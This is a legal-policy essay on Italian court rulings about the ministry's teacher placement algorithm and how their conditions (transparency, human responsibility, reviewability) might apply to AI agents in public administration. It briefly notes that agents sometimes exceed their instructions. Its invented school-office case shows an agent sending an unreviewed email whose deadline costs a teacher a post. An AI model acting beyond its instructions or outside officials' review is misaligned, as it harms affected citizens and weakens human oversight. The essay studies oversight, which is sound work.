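# Italian court rulings on the teacher placement algorithm as a template for overseeing AI agents in public bodies

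## The teacher placement software and the lawsuits it caused

In 2015 and 2016 the Italian education ministry used a computer program to decide where tens of thousands of state school teachers would work. The program sent many teachers hundreds of kilometres from home without explanation, and they sued. Between 2017 and 2020 Italy's administrative courts ruled on the software several times. The judges accepted that a public body may use software to make decisions, provided that people can know the rule the software applies, a competent authority answers for the result, and a human can overturn that result. The software must also not discriminate, and a court must be able to review the whole process.

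These conditions are general enough that they might also govern much newer technology, including AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. The placement program was far simpler: it sorted applications by rules that people had written in advance. The ministry used it for a hiring plan in 2015 and a transfer round in 2016, and the leading judgments come from both.

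### The 2015 hiring plan

Law 107/2015, the school reform that Matteo Renzi's government promoted as *La Buona Scuola* ("The Good School"), authorised the ministry to give permanent contracts to many teachers who had been working on temporary ones. Balsamo (2015) put the target at 102,000. The candidates came from the ranked lists of a 2012 recruitment competition and from older ranked lists called *graduatorie ad esaurimento*. These older lists are closed to newcomers, and qualified teachers on them earn points for qualifications and years of service while they wait for a permanent post.

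Hiring ran in four phases. Phases Zero and A offered about 47,000 posts in total, and the ministry promised everyone in phase A a place in their own province. Phases B and C, where the problems began, were national. Phase B covered posts still vacant in the regular staffing plan, including "support" posts for pupils with disabilities. Phase C added new posts to widen what schools could teach and to cover absences of up to ten days. The Council of State treated phases B and C as a single procedure in judgment 2270 (2019), because teachers filed one application for both and all the contracts had the same legal starting date, 1 September 2015.

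Under paragraph 100 of the statute, applicants ranked every province in Italy and, if they had the specialisation for support teaching, stated whether they preferred support or ordinary posts. Under paragraph 101, the ministry had to go down each applicant's list in order and, within each province, follow the stated preference for the type of post. The program had to combine these preferences with the ranking of applicants by score.

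*Prof neoassunti, così funziona il "cervellone" che assegna le cattedre* (Intravaia, 2015) explained the method in La Repubblica before the program ran. In phase B, the program ranked teachers by score first. If a subject's only vacancy was in Milan and the top scorer lived in Messina, that teacher got the Milan post. If mathematics had 50 vacancies nationwide, the program would pick the 50 highest scorers and then distribute them according to their preferences. Hoping to slow the exodus from the South, the ministry planned a different first step for phase C. The program would take everyone who had ranked a given province first, fill the posts there in order of score, and then return to the phase B method. Unions immediately objected that a teacher with fewer points could beat a colleague with more by ranking the province higher. Intravaia predicted many appeals.

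Other accounts differed. Blitz Quotidiano, summarising a report in Il Messaggero, said that preference took priority over score in phase B. According to Bollettino ADAPT's *Deportazione degli insegnanti dietro una classica polemica d'agosto*, the ministry first designed the algorithm around scores and then gave more weight to geography. Applicants whose lists of a hundred provinces could determine where they would live could not tell which account was right.

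The phase B offers went out on the night of 1 September 2015. The program had run for almost 60 hours, Voltattorni reported in *L'algoritmo-lotteria che sceglie i prof* for the Corriere della Sera. It filled about 9,000 of 16,210 available posts and found no matching candidates for the rest. Nearly 7,000 of the successful teachers would have to move a long way. One music teacher from Pesaro, on the Adriatic coast, was offered a post in Trapani, in western Sicily, which was 91st on her list. In earlier years teachers had named three provinces at most.

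The ministry said the procedure had worked correctly. An official told Voltattorni that everything was automatic, with no human intervention, and that repeated simulations over the summer had always given the same results. That is weak evidence of correctness, because a program that misapplies the law will do so the same way every time. Blitz Quotidiano's *Scuola, 97% prof accetta cattedra* reported that 8,532 teachers accepted their places and 244 refused or did not reply. The high acceptance rate is little evidence that they thought the placement fair, because they could get the permanent contract only by accepting the place they were assigned.

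### How a lower score could win a better post

Teachers complained most often that colleagues with fewer points had done better. An invented example shows how this could happen. Anna and Bruno both teach mathematics, live in Bari and listed Bari as their first choice. Anna has 80 points and Bruno has 60.

1. Phase B has one mathematics vacancy left in the whole country, in Trieste. The program takes Anna first because she has more points. It goes down her list, finds nothing in Bari or in any of the next 88 provinces, and reaches Trieste, her 90th choice. Anna gets Trieste.
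2. Bruno gets nothing in phase B, so he stays in the pool.
3. Some weeks later phase C opens, with new posts, and one of them is in Bari. Anna already has a job and no longer competes. Bruno gets Bari.

Each phase followed the ranking, yet together they reversed it, and Anna would have been better off with a lower score. This example shows one way such a result can arise, but it is not a finding about what the ministry's code did. Some teachers also complained of receiving posts in subjects they had never taught or at the wrong level of school, which the order of the phases alone does not explain.

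### The 2016 transfer round

The following year offered teachers who had just moved a chance to move back. Paragraph 108 of Law 107/2015 provided for an extraordinary round of transfers for the school year 2016/17, covering all vacant posts. The ministry carried it out through ministerial order 241 of 8 April 2016 and a same-day collective agreement with the unions. Teachers who had permanent jobs before the 2015 plan could choose whether to apply and had priority. The round was compulsory for most of those who had joined through phases B and C. It would assign them to one of 319 new territorial areas (*ambiti*), and head teachers would then choose staff from each area.

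A judgment of the Bari labour court, which appears in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria* (2023), contains the text of the agreement. The agreement divided the transfers into four phases, A to D, which are separate from the phases of the hiring plan. Teachers hired from the older closed lists in hiring phase B or C took part in transfer phase C. In that phase, the program first dealt with people who had a legal priority, such as the parents of a disabled child, and then with everyone else. If a teacher didn't list every province, the program added the missing ones. Teachers who filed nothing were still included, with zero points.

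The agreement was also ambiguous on the most important question, whether preference or score took priority. Under one clause, transfers would follow the order of preference among areas, while under another, the system would examine requests from the highest score down. If preference took priority, a teacher who ranked an area first would beat every higher scorer who ranked it second. In May 2023, the Bari court adopted the reasoning of a 2021 judgment from Trani, called the wording unfortunate and held that score came first. The software had applied one of the two readings to the whole country seven years earlier.

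Complaints began as soon as the ministry published the results. Four unions, FLC CGIL, CISL Scuola, UIL Scuola and SNALS, wrote to Prime Minister Renzi in a letter dated 4 August 2015 that plainly describes the 2016 transfers. They reported many anomalies and suspected that someone had set the system up wrongly or that the algorithm did not match the collective agreement. Lettere Meridiane's *Silurato e affondato l'algoritmo* (2016) reported that by September a judge had granted an interim order to a teacher whom the ministry had moved about 1,000 kilometres, while teachers with lower scores stayed closer to home.

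The ministry defended the algorithm but admitted some errors in how it had applied it, according to *Dalla A alla Z* (2016), a review of the year by the education magazine Tuttoscuola. The magazine itself blamed a shortage of posts in the South, where there were too few for all the southern teachers who wanted them. The shortage surely explains the total number of moves, which no program could have avoided, but it does not explain why a teacher with fewer points sometimes got a place that a teacher with more points also wanted.

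### The courts and the law on administrative procedure

People in Italy who want to challenge how a public body has used its powers normally go to a regional administrative tribunal (TAR), which can annul the act. Appeals go to the Council of State (*Consiglio di Stato*), the highest administrative court. Its judgments do not bind later courts as precedent does in England or the United States, but the tribunals usually give them great weight. TAR Lazio, the tribunal in Rome, heard the main teacher cases at first instance.

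Ordinary courts hear employment disputes, but the boundary with the administrative courts was unclear in the teachers' cases. In its ruling on the source code, TAR Lazio (2017) noted that under its settled case law it had jurisdiction only over access to the documents behind the transfers, not over the transfers themselves. Judgment 2270 did not address jurisdiction because the ministry had not raised it on appeal. Meanwhile, labour judges decided many individual claims. In the Bari case, a teacher of law and economics had listed only areas in Calabria but was assigned to Puglia, and the court ordered the ministry to give him a place in Calabria.

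The administrative courts assessed the software under Law 241/1990, the general statute on administrative procedure. The law governs how an authority makes administrative decisions, which are acts that use a legal power to change someone's legal position. Article 1 commits public bodies to efficiency, economy, publicity and transparency. Other provisions require the authority to tell people when it opens a procedure that affects them, put an official in charge of it, and give reasons for the outcome. Articles 22 to 24 let people with an interest in a matter see the documents behind it, subject to listed exceptions. Parliament wrote these rules for officials handling files, so the judges had to work out what each duty means when a program does that work.

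Italian lawyers also distinguish bound from discretionary activity. An activity is bound when the law fixes the result once the facts are known. For example, if the highest scorer must get the vacancy, an official who knows the scores has no choice to make. An activity is discretionary when the authority weighs interests and chooses, as when it decides how to spread extra posts between regions. Placing teachers by score and preference is close to fully bound, which made it a comparatively easy case for automation. The courts disagreed about how far software may be used for more discretionary decisions.

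### The fight over the source code

The first important ruling concerned access to the software. Gilda, a teachers' union, asked the ministry for the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers. On 15 September 2016 the ministry provided a memorandum that summarised the collective agreement and outlined how the software worked. The union's lawyer immediately objected that this was not what the union had requested, and that even the outline omitted some of the agreement's conditions. In October the ministry refused to release the source code, which an outside contractor, HPE Services, had written. It argued that code is not an administrative document and that the law protects software as an intellectual work. TAR Lazio ruled for the union on 22 March 2017, treating the software as a form of administrative act and therefore open to access.

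Gilda and its lawyer then commissioned four engineers, Alessandro Salvucci, Maurizio Giorgi, Emilio Barchiesi and Matteo Scafidi, to study what the ministry released. In a statement on their report, printed by the local outlet Molise Tabloid, the union described them as experts from two Rome universities, Tor Vergata and La Sapienza. The engineers found that the developers had written transfer phase A in COBOL, which dates from around 1960, and phases B, C and D in the programming language C. They judged the code bloated and hard to maintain for such a simple task, and thought several programmers had reworked it over time to different standards.

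They also reported that some lines of the listing were missing, along with files that the code called on and the documentation for the database. They could not establish whether the contractor or the ministry had prepared the input data and run the program. These gaps, they wrote, made it impossible to check fully how the software had moved teachers around the country.

A party to the dispute ordered this report, and the public summary comes from the same party. Even taken at face value, the summary is better evidence of poor documentation than of what caused any specific error, because it does not identify an instruction in the code that sent a particular teacher to the wrong place. Gilda's local coordinator concluded that the algorithm, as designed, could not have worked properly, which goes further than the engineers' quoted words. The engineers examined the 2016 transfer software, so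 their findings do not necessarily apply to the 2015 hiring run.

The ministry came closest to replying on 10 October 2017, when the new education minister, Valeria Fedeli, told Parliament that her staff had "completely re-engineered" the system that processes transfer requests (Fedeli, 2017, *Audizione della Ministra dell'istruzione dell'università e della ricerca Valeria Fedeli*). She added that the 2017 results had come out almost a month earlier than the year before and that nobody had contested them. When discussing the transfers, she did not mention the engineers' report or concede that the old system had been at fault.

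### The judgments

The Council of State first ruled on the subject in judgment 2270. Six other rulings matter here. The most important is that court's judgment 8472 (2019), which restated the conditions for using software most fully.

| Judgment | Date | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR Lazio 3769/2017 | 22 March 2017 | 2016 transfers | Gilda wins access to the source code |
| TAR Lazio 9230/2018 | 2018 | 2016 transfers | Teachers win; the ministry appeals |
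| Council of State 2270/2019 | 8 April 2019 | 2015 hiring | Teachers win on appeal |
| Council of State 8472/2019 | 13 December 2019 | 2016 transfers | The ministry's appeal against 9230/2018 fails |
| Council of State 8473 and 8474/2019 | 13 December 2019 | 2016 transfers | Companion rulings, also against the ministry |
| Council of State 881/2020 | 4 February 2020 | 2016 transfers | Same line, again against the ministry |

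The claimants in judgment 2270 were upper secondary teachers from the Bari lists whom the ministry had hired in phase B. They had asked for upper secondary posts but were offered posts in lower secondary schools in distant provinces, teaching subjects they had never taught. Weeks later, in phase C, lower-ranked colleagues got the subject and school level they had asked for, in their home province. TAR Lazio rejected the teachers' claim in December 2016.

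On appeal, the Council of State issued an interim order in August 2017 telling the ministry to reconsider these teachers "beyond IT automatisms" and offer them suitable local posts. The ministry did so, and the teachers were back in upper secondary schools by the 2018/19 school year. The final judgment made those assignments permanent and awarded the teachers 6,000 euros in costs. The court also took the corrections as indirect confirmation that the automated results had conflicted with paragraphs 100 and 101 of the reform. That inference is fair but not strong, since the ministry had made the corrections under a court order.

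The second group of teachers had joined in hiring phase C and took part in the 2016 transfers. They complained that the program had sent them far away despite vacancies in their preferred provinces. TAR Lazio upheld their claim in judgment 9230/2018 on two grounds. First, the ministry had not lifted a five-year rule that tied support teachers to support posts, which shut them out of ordinary posts in this round and treated them unequally. Second, it had handed the whole procedure to an algorithm unknown to outsiders. In a parallel case, 9224/2018, which La Nuova Procedura Civile (2019) quotes through a later ruling, the same tribunal objected that an "impersonal algorithm" had replaced real administrative activity.

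The ministry appealed, arguing that the algorithm merely put its directives into mathematical form. The Council of State dismissed the appeal in judgment 8472 and agreed with the tribunal about the support teachers. It also reached the same result as the tribunal on the software, but its reason was that nobody could understand how the program had assigned the available posts. It had no objection to automation as such.

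The Council of State explained how the two cases differed. In the first, the teachers had proved individual breaches of the law. In the second, the claimants challenged the method itself, and its lack of transparency was enough for the court to strike down the procedure. The contrast is slightly less sharp than this suggests, because judgment 2270 had already called the impossibility of understanding the program a defect in its own right, although the judges in that case also had evidence of wrong results. After judgment 8472, a claimant could win without showing that the software had broken a particular rule in their case.

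## How an AI agent differs from the placement program

The Council of State could fault the ministry for not explaining the placement program because an explanation was possible in principle. People had written the program's rules, and an expert with the complete code, the data and enough time could have traced how it moved a given teacher. AI agents produce their results differently, so the court's conditions may not apply to them unchanged.

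### Three kinds of system

In a rule-based program, people write all the rules in advance and the computer applies them to the data. If two teachers want the same post, a rule in the code determines who gets it.

In a learned model, people choose the training data and the general form of the calculation. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in the calculation until its results fit past cases. For each new case, the model gives a score or a category. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a model that scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts, with weights drawn from old child welfare records.

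An AI agent combines a language model with tools such as databases, email or forms. The language model is itself a learned model, which a developer has trained on huge amounts of text. Ordinary software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. The software gives the model the goal, its instructions, a list of tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to look someone up in a register.
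3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop starts again, until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

Nobody writes an AI agent's sequence of steps in advance. Each step depends on the model's output in that round, which depends on the results returned in earlier rounds.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides AI systems more finely, into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. It starts a new category wherever a technical difference changes what citizens, officials or auditors can do. Experts can inspect the learned logic of a glass-box system, such as the Allegheny tool, but not that of a black box. General-purpose systems are black boxes that a developer, usually an outside company, trains for broad use and that other organisations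 then adapt. Agents are general-purpose systems that also act on their surroundings over time. A public body that deploys an agent therefore faces the opacity of a black box, dependence on a supplier and the new problem of supervising the agent's actions.

### What the Council of State meant by artificial intelligence

The Council of State has itself distinguished an algorithm from AI, in judgment 7891/2021, which concerned a tender to supply high-end pacemakers to public healthcare bodies. Baldini and De Benedetto (2024) translate the main passages in *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language*. A pacemaker earned 15 points if it had algorithms for both preventing and treating a type of abnormally fast heart rhythm, and 7 if it had only one of them. The tender commission gave 15 points to Microport and 7 to its competitor Abbott, because Abbott's treatment function did not start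 by itself and a clinician had to operate it through an external device.

Abbott sued, and the regional tribunal in Milan agreed with the company. The tribunal defined an algorithm as a finite sequence of clear instructions that produces a certain result, so it did not matter who or what started the sequence. A device that recognised the arrhythmia and began treatment on its own would involve AI, which the tender had not asked for. The tribunal linked AI to the study of "intelligent agents", meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act to maximise their chance of reaching a goal.

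The Council of State reversed the ruling on 25 November 2021. It accepted the tribunal's definition as the ordinary one, but held that in technological systems an algorithm implies automation, which reduces human intervention. *Sulla definizione di algoritmo* (Filicetti, 2023) explains that the extra points were meant to reward more advanced devices, so it made no sense to give full marks to software that depended entirely on a human operator. The court added that AI differs from a traditional algorithm, which only applies preset rules and parameters. AI uses machine learning, constantly works out new criteria for drawing inferences from data, and makes decisions on that basis.

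Under this test, the placement program is clearly an algorithm. An agent counts as AI, but the description fits it poorly because the court considered only how a system gets its rules, not what it can do with them. A model that only scores a file would therefore fall into the same class as an agent that also writes to the applicant and changes the register.

The word "constantly" in the court's description is also a problem. Most language models' parameters stay fixed until a new version is released. An agent adapts during a case because new information enters its record, without further training. Read literally, the court's description might exclude such an agent. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because its definition of an AI system makes adaptation after deployment optional. Benelli presents that definition alongside the judgment in *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza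 amministrativa*.

The Milan tribunal's phrase about intelligent agents describes the technology more closely because it includes perceiving and acting, but it would also cover much simpler machines. Paolucci (2022), in *Algoritmi e intelligenza artificiale alla ricerca di una definizione*, objects that automation now features in both of the Council of State's concepts, which leaves a grey area between them. Baldini and De Benedetto defend the court's definition of an algorithm as a sensible answer to one tender, but concede that it is quite inadequate out of context. Their reading is better because the tender did not require AI, so the court had no need to define it precisely. The court's remarks are therefore a weak basis for deciding which rules should govern agents.

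### Five properties of the placement program

The 2019 judgments relied on five properties of the placement program, mostly without discussing them. Learned models that only give a score have most of these properties, but agents have few.

| Property | Placement program | Learned model that gives a score | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote the rule in advance | Yes | No, training produced it | No, people wrote only instructions |
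| Same input, same output | Yes | Usually, until someone retrains it | Not reliably |
| One identifiable moment of decision | Yes | Yes, if the score settles the case | No |
| Closed set of possible actions | Yes | Yes | Only if its tools are very narrow |
| One system under one authority | Largely | Often | Rarely |

An office can publish an agent's instructions for anyone to read, but an instruction such as "give priority to serious family hardship" does not determine the result. The result also depends on what the model treats as serious, which is determined by billions of parameters that no official wrote.

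Rule-based programs can also be hard to follow, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of interacting rules may exceed what a person can grasp. But the obstacle for the engineers who examined the 2016 transfer software was missing files and documentation, which someone could in principle have supplied. An AI agent may not have a complete written rule that anyone could provide.

Repeatability is more complicated than the table suggests. The ministry defended the 2015 run by saying that its simulations always gave the same results. The Naples tribunal, in judgment 7003/2022, also in Benelli's collection, counted it as a merit of algorithms in general that the same terms always lead to the same outcome. But language models usually choose each word partly at random. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wrote that his government's agent may answer identical questions differently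 because it adapts to wording and context (Fedorov, in *Diia.AI*).

Engineers can remove most of the randomness from an AI agent's results, but the results will still depend on wording. Two teachers with the same facts but differently worded letters might get different results, even if each result is repeatable. For people who want equal treatment, this sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem than randomness.

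The placement program ran and produced a list, which teachers could challenge. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that with agents, attention has to shift from single decisions to a continuing process, which someone has to watch while it runs. Italian administrative procedures have always had preparatory steps before the final act, but with an agent, the software picks those steps and may pick different ones for each person.

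An AI agent can also take a wider range of actions. The placement program could only match teachers with places. An agent has a finite list of tools too, and a careful office will keep it short, but a single email tool lets the agent send any message to any address, and agents sometimes go beyond their instructions.

The ministry depended on a contractor for the 2016 code, but the finished program did one job for one authority. An AI agent typically runs on a model that an outside company trained and can replace, and it may query registers that several other public bodies keep.

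### What public bodies use agents for

Some government systems advise the public or prepare work for officials, while others act by changing records or sending out documents. The difference matters in law because an official can reject a draft decision before it affects anyone, but any human check on an action may come after the system has taken it.

GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the British government's website, gives advice. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It is not yet a full agent, but the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) reports that the assistant's developers were already working on ways to pass users to individual departments' agents.

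The FDA, the American food and drug regulator, has gone further and made agentic tools available to all its employees. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) lists pre-market product reviews, inspections and compliance work among the tasks. The agency says the tools assist its staff and have human oversight built in.

Germany has tried agents on work much closer to that of a school office. On 9 March 2026 its federal digital ministry launched the Agentic AI Hub, which pairs municipalities with start-ups. The OECD's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026) lists 18 projects in 17 municipalities, on tasks that include housing benefit and naturalisation. The ministry's results report, BMDS's *Ergebnisbericht Agentic AI Hub*, counts 20 pilots in 19 municipalities, using nine products. The agents are meant to support caseworkers and give them more time for complex cases, according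 to the Digital Hub Initiative's *Agentic AI Hub* page.

The ministry concluded that the pilots had proved that the technology works, which is a lot to claim from a short first round that it ran and judged itself. According to a Bundestag paper, only 212,849 euros were set aside for the pilots themselves.

Ukraine's Diia.AI is the clearest case of a system that acts. A user of the government's Diia portal can request an income certificate in a chat and receive the finished document in their account. In May 2026 the government extended the agent to its mobile app, where it issues residency certificates for adults and children, alerts people to traffic fines and gives them a payment link. It was still in open beta then, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* reports more than 200,000 users.

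These services are simple, however. A certificate repeats what a register already contains, and nobody has to weigh one person's claim against another's. Fedorov also writes that data from state registers does not reach the cloud-based language model, which suggests that the model works out what the user wants and more conventional software produces the document. None of these governments describes an agent that decides contested cases between citizens on its own. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) write in *Italy* that even ordinary machine learning is less common in Italian public administration than rule-based software.

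### Research on supervising agents

Researchers know little about how agents behave inside public bodies. Rystrøm and colleagues examined how precisely their field writes about AI. They collected the most-cited papers from leading journals in public administration and digital government for each year from 2019 to 2025, with a final sample of 91. For each paper, they recorded the kind of system used to motivate the argument, the kind studied and the kind the conclusions covered. A language model helped extract the claims, but people did all the classifying.

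Fifty papers, or 55%, gave too little detail to identify the system. In 31%, the opening argument was about a materially different kind of system from the one studied, and 41% drew conclusions that went beyond their evidence. None of the papers studied agents. The sampling method may partly explain this, since recent papers have had less time to gather citations. The error rates are probably underestimates, because the second coder could remove a criticism but not add one.

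The Italian rulings concern a hand-coded system, so applying them wholesale to agents risks overgeneralising. Similarly, Rystrøm and colleagues argue that findings about chatbots, where a person can review each answer, do not transfer to agents that work across several systems with no review at each step.

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are organised for that kind of supervision. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They took five requirements from the literature: coordination between departments, visibility of what the agent is doing, testing before deployment, security, and auditing.

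The officials said that separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility approved a project when it started or changed, but that supervision was generally not continuous after that. Some teams cut back their plans before showing them to these units. Only one official mentioned a body with formal authority over AI specifically.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that approval triggered by events cannot keep up with agents, which generate events constantly, and that the departments using an agent must do part of the supervising. Six people are weak evidence for this, especially since all of them came from a course that Schmitz coordinated. The six were also describing existing digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is a forecast, though a plausible one. A ministry can sensibly approve a placement program before its annual run, but a single approval covers little of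 what an agent does if it writes to teachers every day.

### A school-office agent

An invented case makes it possible to apply each of the court's conditions to the same facts. Suppose that a regional school office uses an agent to handle transfer requests. National rules rank teachers by score and preference, but they let the office favour a teacher in serious hardship and leave it to judge what is serious. The agent works through six steps:

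1. It reads each request and its attachments, and extracts the subject, the score, the preferred areas and any claim of hardship.
2. It asks for missing documents by email and sets a deadline.
3. It queries registers: the ministry's staff records for years of service, the population register for residence and family, and social security records for disabilities.
4. It weighs the hardship claims, grades each one as none, moderate or serious, and writes a short justification.
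5. It assigns the posts by combining score, preference and hardship grade, and enters the results in the staffing database.
6. It notifies the teachers and gives reasons.

The agent can change the order of its steps, for example by going back to ask for another document if a register contradicts a teacher's letter. An outside company supplies the language model. The head of the office approved the agent's written instructions, and staff can read a log of its messages and queries. In the basic version, nobody approves individual assignments before the notices go out. In a variant, an official must confirm the proposed list before the agent enters it in the database.

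Grading hardship is discretionary, and judgment 2270 held that authorities must not leave discretion to software. Once the grades exist, assigning the posts involves almost no discretion. The office could have the agent call a conventional sorting program for that step, so that anyone with the same data could rerun the ranking. But the grades would still come from the language model, and the justification beside a grade may not reflect how the model produced it.

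Two teachers, Carla and Dario, have equal scores and want the only vacancy in Lecce. Each cares for a father with the same illness. Carla's letter gives the diagnosis, but Dario's is vague, so the agent emails him to ask for a specialist's certificate within ten days. No official sees the email before it goes out, and the hospital takes three weeks to issue the certificate. The agent grades Carla's hardship as serious and Dario's as moderate, and Carla gets the post. The sorting program has made no mistake and would produce the same list if run again. Dario loses the post because of the deadline in the agent's email.

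## Whether software may decide at all, and how much discretion it may have

Dario's most basic complaint would be that no official dealt with his case before he lost the post. In 2018 and 2019 TAR Lazio would probably have annulled the decision for that reason alone. The Council of State is more favourable to automation, but its two main judgments differ on the software's legal status and how much it may decide.

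### The tribunal's case against automated decisions

TAR Lazio set out its restrictive view in judgments 9224 to 9230 of 2018 and kept to it in judgments 6606 and 10964 of 2019. In 6606, the court repeated and fully endorsed the reasoning of 9224 (text in La Nuova Procedura Civile, *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi*, 2019).

The tribunal reasoned that an authority has to look at the particular facts of each case. The ministry had used a mechanism that could not do this, and in the tribunal's view no procedure was large or complicated enough to justify that. The tribunal also cited articles 2 and 6 to 10 of Law 241/1990, which require the authority to notify people, put an official in charge, and consider the documents and arguments that people submit. It said an algorithm could "never" secure these guarantees, even if it was programmed to consider personal circumstances,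 qualifications and scores.

The other premises concerned reasons and the right of defence. If an authority does not explain a decision, neither the person affected nor a judge can follow how it reached the result, and the right to go to court under Article 24 of the Constitution loses much of its value. In judgment 10964, quoted at length in *I principi della legalità algoritmica* (Carloni, 2020), the tribunal concluded that even perfect software could never fully replace an inquiry by a human official and could only assist the official who ran the procedure.

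Not all of these premises support such a broad conclusion. The ministry's failure to give reasons was a fault in how it used the program. A better program could have shown each teacher the names and scores of those who got the posts she wanted. The objection about individual facts is also weak where the law allows only scores and preferences to count.

The argument from Law 241/1990 is stronger. Carloni finds the tribunal's wording perhaps too sweeping but agrees that the statute was written with a human official in mind, and notes that the 1990 reform created the post of official in charge to give the administration a "human face". Other legislation did not clearly authorise automated decisions either. The Digital Administration Code, Italy's main law on computerised public services, did not mention them. A 1993 decree had at least provided that authorities would normally prepare their acts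 with automated systems, but a 2016 reform repealed that provision.

### The Council of State's reply

Seven weeks before TAR Lazio issued judgment 6606 on 27 May 2019, the Council of State had taken a different view in judgment 2270. It held that automation should generally be encouraged in procedures that involve huge numbers of applications, certain and verifiable data, and no discretion. The court reasoned that software would be faster and more impartial, and would leave no room for an official's carelessness or malice. It relied on Article 97 of the Constitution, which requires sound and impartial administration, and said that the article even calls for such sorting to be done without human intervention.

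Carloni cites a 1995 judgment in which the same court had already praised computers because, unlike people, they do not lose concentration during repetitive work. But the placement program was a poor example of these advantages, since the judges went on to find its results apparently illogical and irrational.

*Il giudice amministrativo e gli algoritmi* (Ferrara, 2019) argues that the two courts disagreed less than it seemed. Both wanted people to exercise discretion and judges to review it. The Council of State thought people should exercise that discretion earlier, when the authority writes the rule, whereas the tribunal thought some of it always remained at the point of decision. Ferrara also doubts that any administrative activity is purely bound, meaning that it leaves no room for discretion.

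This account helps explain where the discretion goes, but it understates the practical difference between the two courts' positions. If the ministry had used a transparent program that followed the statute exactly, the Council of State would have had no reason to object to the software, but the tribunal would still have annulled the transfers because no official had run the procedure.

### Computerised act or organisational module

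In paragraph 8.2 of judgment 2270, the Council of State described the rule inside an algorithm as a general administrative rule that people make and the machine only applies. Like other such rules, it must be public, reasonable and proportionate. It must also settle every possible case in advance, "even the most improbable". The authority cannot leave discretion to the software, so it must weigh the competing interests when it designs the tool. The court concluded that software is in every respect a "computerised administrative act" (*atto amministrativo informatico*).

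On this theory, the program resembles a regulation. A claimant can challenge the rule itself as well as a particular placement, and Ferrara compares each placement to the mere execution of an earlier act. It also seems to follow that an authority that changes the program changes a legal rule, and should answer for that as it would for amending a regulation. This would be awkward for an office whose supplier can replace the language model behind its agent.

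In the same paragraph, the judges wrote that the authority must keep testing and updating the algorithm, especially in the case of deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. This is puzzling, because no official writes the rule that a deep learning system applies, so the court's own description of an algorithm does not fit it. The remark may allow a learned model to do preparatory work, such as recognising types of document, as long as the authority tests it. It gives little support for letting a model weigh interests, which the court had just ruled out.

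Eight months later, in judgment 8472, the Council of State dropped the label. It explained that the ministry had entrusted software with the process of forming the decision, not just used a new form to express the authority's will, as with a computerised administrative act. The court therefore called the algorithm an "organisational module" (paragraph 10), a tool for running the procedure and gathering facts. The procedure remains an ordinary administrative one, and the legal act is the authority's decision.

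If the software is only a tool, it matters less whether the rule it applies leaves room for discretion. In paragraph 11 the court saw no reason, in principle or in practice, to limit algorithms to bound activity. It even doubted the distinction between bound and discretionary activity, since every use of public power requires at least some checking of the choice against the purposes of the law. It said discretionary activity could also benefit from algorithms "in the abstract", especially where the discretion is technical. Italian lawyers use "technical discretion" to mean expert judgement about uncertain facts, such as whether a building is safe, rather than a choice between competing interests.

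In return, the court set minimum conditions for every public decision that uses an algorithm. One is that the authority must be able to check that the result is logical and lawful.

The module theory suits AI agents better because it does not depend on a complete written rule, but it can make important choices look like office organisation. The judges warned in judgment 8472 that selecting data and criteria involves values and is far from neutral. Judgment 2270 addresses this problem more directly by requiring the authority to settle those choices in the rule.

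The passage on discretion also carries less weight than its wording suggests. The dispute concerned posts that the ministry assigned by objective criteria, so the court did not need to decide whether software may exercise discretion. The court presented its remarks as a supplement to judgment 2270, which it did not overrule, so a later court could draw on either judgment.

Recent cases favour the module theory. ANCI Marche, an association of municipalities, reports that the Council of State applied the theory to AI in judgment 4929/2025, on access to documents. The court described everything from algorithms to machine learning as a "procedural module" for exercising public power more efficiently. It repeated this in judgment 4520/2026, about a recruitment examination. Neither case required the court to decide whether a machine may choose between competing interests.

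### Why the court did not apply all of Law 241/1990

The ministry also argued on appeal that it did not have to notify teachers when it opened the transfer procedure. In paragraph 16 of judgment 8472, the Council of State rejected the tribunal's view that the whole of Law 241/1990 applies to automated activity. The court reasoned that Parliament had designed the statute before the technological revolution, and that applying all its detailed rules mechanically would not remove the dangers of algorithms. It also disliked the tribunal's references to Orwell and asked for a less emotional approach.

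The court considered transparency to be what people need most, and linked it to the duty to give reasons. The ministry had assumed that the program's operations complied with the law, but an authority must always prove that they do and explain how in technical terms, including what instructions it gave and how the software worked.

The court cited the rules on giving notice that a procedure has opened and on the official in charge as examples of rules that authorities need not apply rigidly. It added that the official in charge clearly cannot be a machine unless legislation expressly says so. This is ambiguous, but the court probably meant that a person must stay in charge without necessarily doing everything the statute assigns to the role. Without a person in charge, it is hard to see who could carry out the checks that the same judgment requires.

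Giving up individual notices made little difference in the placement program. A ministerial order had announced the transfers, and once a teacher's score and preferences were correct, there was little left to argue about. Individual notices matter more in a procedure with real discretion, because new facts or a good argument can change the result.

Before the Council of State ruled, Cavallaro and Smorto, whom Carloni quotes, argued that if nobody handles a case, people have no one to address and cannot usefully take part. Responsibility for the decision may also become so dispersed that nobody bears it. This objection applies to paragraph 16, especially when software handles discretionary cases. Carloni is more sympathetic to the court's direction but holds that the principles of fair procedure must still apply, in adapted form, when decisions are automated.

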